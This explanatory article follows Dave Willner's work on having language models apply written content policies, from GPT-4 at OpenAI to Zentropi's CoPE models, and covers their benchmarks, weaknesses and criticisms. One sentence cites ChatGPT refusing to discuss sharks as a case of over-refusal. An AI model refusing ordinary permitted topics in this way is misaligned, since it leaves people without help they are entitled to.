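Since leaving OpenAI, Willner has worked mainly on getting large language models, AI systems that read instructions and answer in words, to apply written content rules. He started this work with GPT-4 at OpenAI, continued it at Stanford, and then co-founded Zentropi, a startup that offers a small model built for this purpose. This kind of moderation has become much cheaper and faster, but its accuracy is harder to judge because the developers ran most of the published tests themselves.

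### How GPT-4 applied a written policy

In August 2022, Willner and a couple of engineers gave GPT-4 a content policy and asked it to sort content by following its text. Within a week or two, its decisions matched Willner's more than 90% of the time, he said in the Harvard talk that Iyer published. OpenAI described the method publicly in August 2023.

The method, called policy-driven classification, gives a language model the policy along with each post, so the policy writer can change the model's decisions by editing the policy. A traditional classifier doesn't take the policy as input and needs new labels and training whenever the rules change.

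In the process Weng and colleagues describe, an expert writes the policy, picks a small number of examples and labels them. GPT-4 then labels the same examples without seeing the expert's answers. Where the two disagree, the expert asks GPT-4 for its reasons and rewrites any wording that caused the disagreement. The expert repeats this until satisfied. A company with a lot of content can then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller and cheaper model.

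In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024), Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, his research partner at Stanford, found that if a policy bans attacks on "protected groups" without listing them, a model may overlook gender or start protecting hobbyists. An expert might notice that the model had flagged an insult to stamp collectors, learn from its explanation that it had counted them as a protected group, and add a list to the policy. By contrast, when Facebook's contractors in India misunderstood "sexually explicit", the company had to correct a whole workforce.

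When an expert and a model disagree about a label, the expert is sometimes wrong. Willner said that he once thought a model's label was wrong, but that its explanation fitted the policy text better than his own reasoning did.

OpenAI said the method could cut the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours. It also found that GPT-4 did worse than experienced moderators but better than lightly trained people, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* called some of the company's claims "perhaps somewhat questionable".

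### What 90% agreement means

A model that is right 90% of the time can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break a rule, and the model is right 90% of the time both on those posts and on the posts that don't. It flags 90 of the 100 violations and 990 of the other 9,900 posts, so only one in twelve flagged posts breaks the rule.

The same model could be quite useful as a first filter. People would check 1,080 posts instead of 10,000 and would miss ten violations. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) reports that language models matched human verdicts on 90% of a set of 50,000 comments, and proposes using them to screen out harmless posts and to look for possible mistakes by human raters.

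Willner did not say how many items his test contained or how many broke the rules. The test also measured GPT-4's agreement only with him, so if he had misapplied the policy, it would have counted the same mistake by GPT-4 as correct.

The result is also hard to compare with the 40% agreement among Facebook's reviewers, because that figure probably required all twelve to give the same answer. GPT-4 may therefore have been no more accurate than one good reviewer. Its main advantage would have been that a company could use the same model for every decision, instead of thousands of reviewers who each understand the rules in their own way.

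### Stanford and the limits of general-purpose models

After OpenAI, Willner became a non-resident fellow at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. Chakrabarti, who had founded and led Facebook's civic integrity team, held the same fellowship and had been thinking about similar ideas. In January 2024, they published an article with advice on writing policies for models like GPT-4.

Some of the advice would also have suited human moderators, such as defining every important term and stating what each category excludes. Other advice was specific to models, such as putting key terms in bold, which seemed to help. The order of the categories also seemed to matter, because a model tended to choose the first one that fitted. Willner and Chakrabarti therefore suggested starting with the most common category, which is often allowed content, and moving a category up if missing it would be especially serious.

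The advice about order also points to a weakness, since a model can make different decisions under two policies that mean the same thing to a person but list their categories in a different order.

Willner and Chakrabarti acknowledged other problems. General-purpose models were "quite brittle" and tended to lose track of long instructions. They cost too much per decision and were too slow to check posts in real time. The policies that worked best were repetitive and hard for people to read, which weakens part of the method's appeal, that people and the model can use the same document.

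At Harvard, Willner compared moderating with GPT-4 to driving a Ferrari to the grocery store. It gets you there, but it is very expensive and most people don't have one. By then, he and Chakrabarti had begun training smaller models.

### Why Willner blamed classification

In his Harvard talk in March 2024, Willner explained why he worked on this. He thought people were too quick to blame bad moderation on a company's bad values. He compared the debate to the problem of evil in theology, with Mark Zuckerberg in the place of God. Critics question whether Zuckerberg is good, but Willner argued that he is very far from all-powerful, because nobody knows how to sort billions of posts reliably.

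One of his examples was slurs that a group has reclaimed. A rule that lets members of the group use the word among themselves is easy to agree on but hard to apply, because a moderator usually can't tell who belongs to the group or whom they are talking to. Another was the Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph of a girl after a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook could allow every photo that has won a Pulitzer, but then every moderator would have to recognise them all.

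These cases show that poor classification can defeat a policy that everybody accepts, but not that it is usually the main problem. Willner's 2019 dispute with Facebook was largely about values, since the company could easily identify politicians and the question was whether to exempt them. He expected such disputes to increase as classification improved, because the choice of rules would then have more effect on what people saw.

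Willner thought AI alignment had inherited the classification problem, as ChatGPT's refusal to discuss sharks suggested. He said the problem arose whether people or a second AI model sorted the training examples.

Better classification would help alignment most where a rater can recognise a good answer, and less where the rater cannot, as with a long technical argument containing a subtle mistake.

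### Training CoPE to follow the policy

Willner and Chakrabarti founded Zentropi to carry on this work. Its first model, CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), came out in July 2025, according to *Zentropi CoPE*, a guide from ROOST, a nonprofit that shares online safety tools. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explained in *CoPE* that they started with Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They then trained it to take any policy and any piece of text and answer 1 if the text met the policy's criteria or 0 if it did not.

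A model already has a general idea of what hate speech looks like and may use that instead of the policy. To address this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on contradictory examples, labelling the same posts under several policies, some strict and some permissive. One policy might ban even small slights against many groups, while another banned only violent threats against a few. The same post could break the first policy and comply with the second, so the model could get both right only by using the policy text. They wrote five main policies for each subject. For some subjects, they also made three to five variants of each policy, for example by taking one group off the protected list.

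This training works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find and fix unclear wording, the team used a method they called binocular labeling. They had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reword each policy without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, then labelled the same posts under both versions. If the labels differed, the wording was probably ambiguous, so people reviewed those posts and revised the policy. They repeated this until the two versions produced nearly the same labels.

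Binocular labeling saved a lot of work because people reviewed only the posts where the two versions disagreed. But if GPT-4 misread both versions in the same way, nobody would notice, and the mistake would go into CoPE's training as a correct answer.

The team also avoided policies that depended on whether a claim was true or, as in Willner's rules for Facebook, on an author's intentions.

### How CoPE compares with larger models

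Chakrabarti and colleagues compared CoPE with GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. They scored the models on F1, which reflects both false alarms and missed violations and has a maximum of 100%.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, developers' own test | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, public Ethos test | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
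| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

These are good results for a model that, by its developers' estimate, is about 1% of the size of the largest ones. CoPE can run on a single graphics chip and answer in less than a fifth of a second. However, most of the test material came from the same process as the training material. The developers tested CoPE on posts and policies it had not seen, but CoPE, unlike GPT-4o, had learned from labels produced in the same way as the test answers. The two models tied on Ethos, which other researchers created.

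Zentropi released a second version, CoPE-B, in May 2026. It has 25 billion parameters, uses about 4 billion of them at a time, and can take much longer policies. In Zentropi's own tests, published in *CoPE-B-A4B*, it had an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the first CoPE and 0.78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The new version leads GPT-5.4 overall but beats it in only two of the seven subjects, toxic speech and violence. The developers define toxic speech narrowly, as rudeness toward other people in the conversation, and GPT-5.4 flagged far too much under that policy. CoPE's training may help most in cases like this, where a platform's definition differs from the usual one.

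About a quarter of the posts that CoPE-B flagged in these tests did not break the policy. If violations are rarer on a real platform than in the tests, a larger share of its flags will be wrong.

There is still little outside evidence of how well CoPE-B works. ROOST tested its speed and found that it answered in well under a second, but said there were no reliable benchmarks for comparing the accuracy of safety models. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, installed CoPE-B in June 2026 to evaluate it, and one of its teams was using it to refine policies. The foundation's public log of the work, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing*, contains no accuracy results. Zentropi also sells a version that handles images, but the scores in Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM* come from tests on text.

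By January 2026, people had used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photos. That month, Willner (2026) described in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* how he had used Zentropi to build a filter for such requests in about an hour, with real examples from X. He argued that platforms that still allowed these requests had decided not to stop them.

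He had not tested the filter on a second set of examples and expected it to do somewhat worse there. But his criticism of the platforms doesn't depend on a very accurate filter, because many users were typing plain requests such as "undress", and even a mediocre filter would have caught a lot of them. The filter would do nothing about image models that people download and run themselves, which Willner had worried about in 2024.

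### Objections to moderation by language model

Willner acknowledged at Harvard that language models would be biased and make mistakes. He argued that human moderators are biased too, and that their mix of biases changes as staff leave every nine months or so. He thought a model's biases at least stay the same long enough for engineers to study and correct them.

This argument is reasonable if somebody studies the biases. Chakrabarti and colleagues had not systematically checked how CoPE treats different groups, and had tested it only in English. Zentropi said in May 2026 that it was still evaluating bias. The biases also stay the same only until the next version. On sexual content, the score fell from 0.95 with the first CoPE to 0.81 with CoPE-B, and Zentropi advises customers who switch to revise their policies. A single model's mistake can also affect every platform that uses it.

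In a 2025 report, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law raised human rights concerns about moderation by language models. One issue is whether people who want to appeal can find out why a post was removed. Willner had presented this as a strength of language models, because they can record a reason for every decision. He admitted that nobody knows whether these reasons reflect real reasoning, but found them useful for correcting the policy. CoPE returns only a 1 or a 0, which makes it faster but leaves no reason for the decision. Its developers left explanations for future work.

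Willner also thought European rules requiring human involvement wrongly assumed that a person's answer would be better. Zentropi, however, discourages using its own product for high-stakes decisions without human review.

The same technology can help a government censor people. Willner said so, describing it as a way to sort things into piles, whatever the piles are for. Chakrabarti and colleagues cited Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, which counted at least 21 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to remove disfavored speech with machine learning. They suggested releasing such models under licenses that forbid mass surveillance, but admitted that these licenses are hard to enforce. Zentropi released CoPE-B under a license without such limits and lists surveillance only as a discouraged use.

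The developers hope that cheap moderation will let small communities enforce their own standards instead of adopting those of a large platform, but they acknowledge that this depends on who ends up using it.

During questions after the Harvard talk, a law professor from the University of Toronto challenged the basis of Willner's argument, saying that applying a general rule to a real case is "deeply normative all the way down". On this view, when people disagree about a case, there may be no correct answer to find. A court settles the matter for a time, and people accept the result if they trust the process. A model's decision can also settle it, but somebody still has to explain why people should accept that decision.

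Willner agreed about legitimacy and said that values and implementation were not completely separate. He maintained that following instructions is partly a technical skill, which people can have or lack, and that courts' methods could never handle the number of decisions a large platform makes.

CoPE's design is consistent with both positions. Its developers used only policies clear enough to produce nearly the same labels each time, which excludes many of the disputes the professor had in mind. Within those limits, a model can be better or worse at following the text, but the definitions still contain value judgments. For example, the sample hate speech policy that Willner and Chakrabarti published in 2024 protects religion and caste but not political ideology, and improving classification could not show whether that list is right. Willner suggested that models might help gather many people's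 views on what the rules should be, though he said this was outside his expertise.
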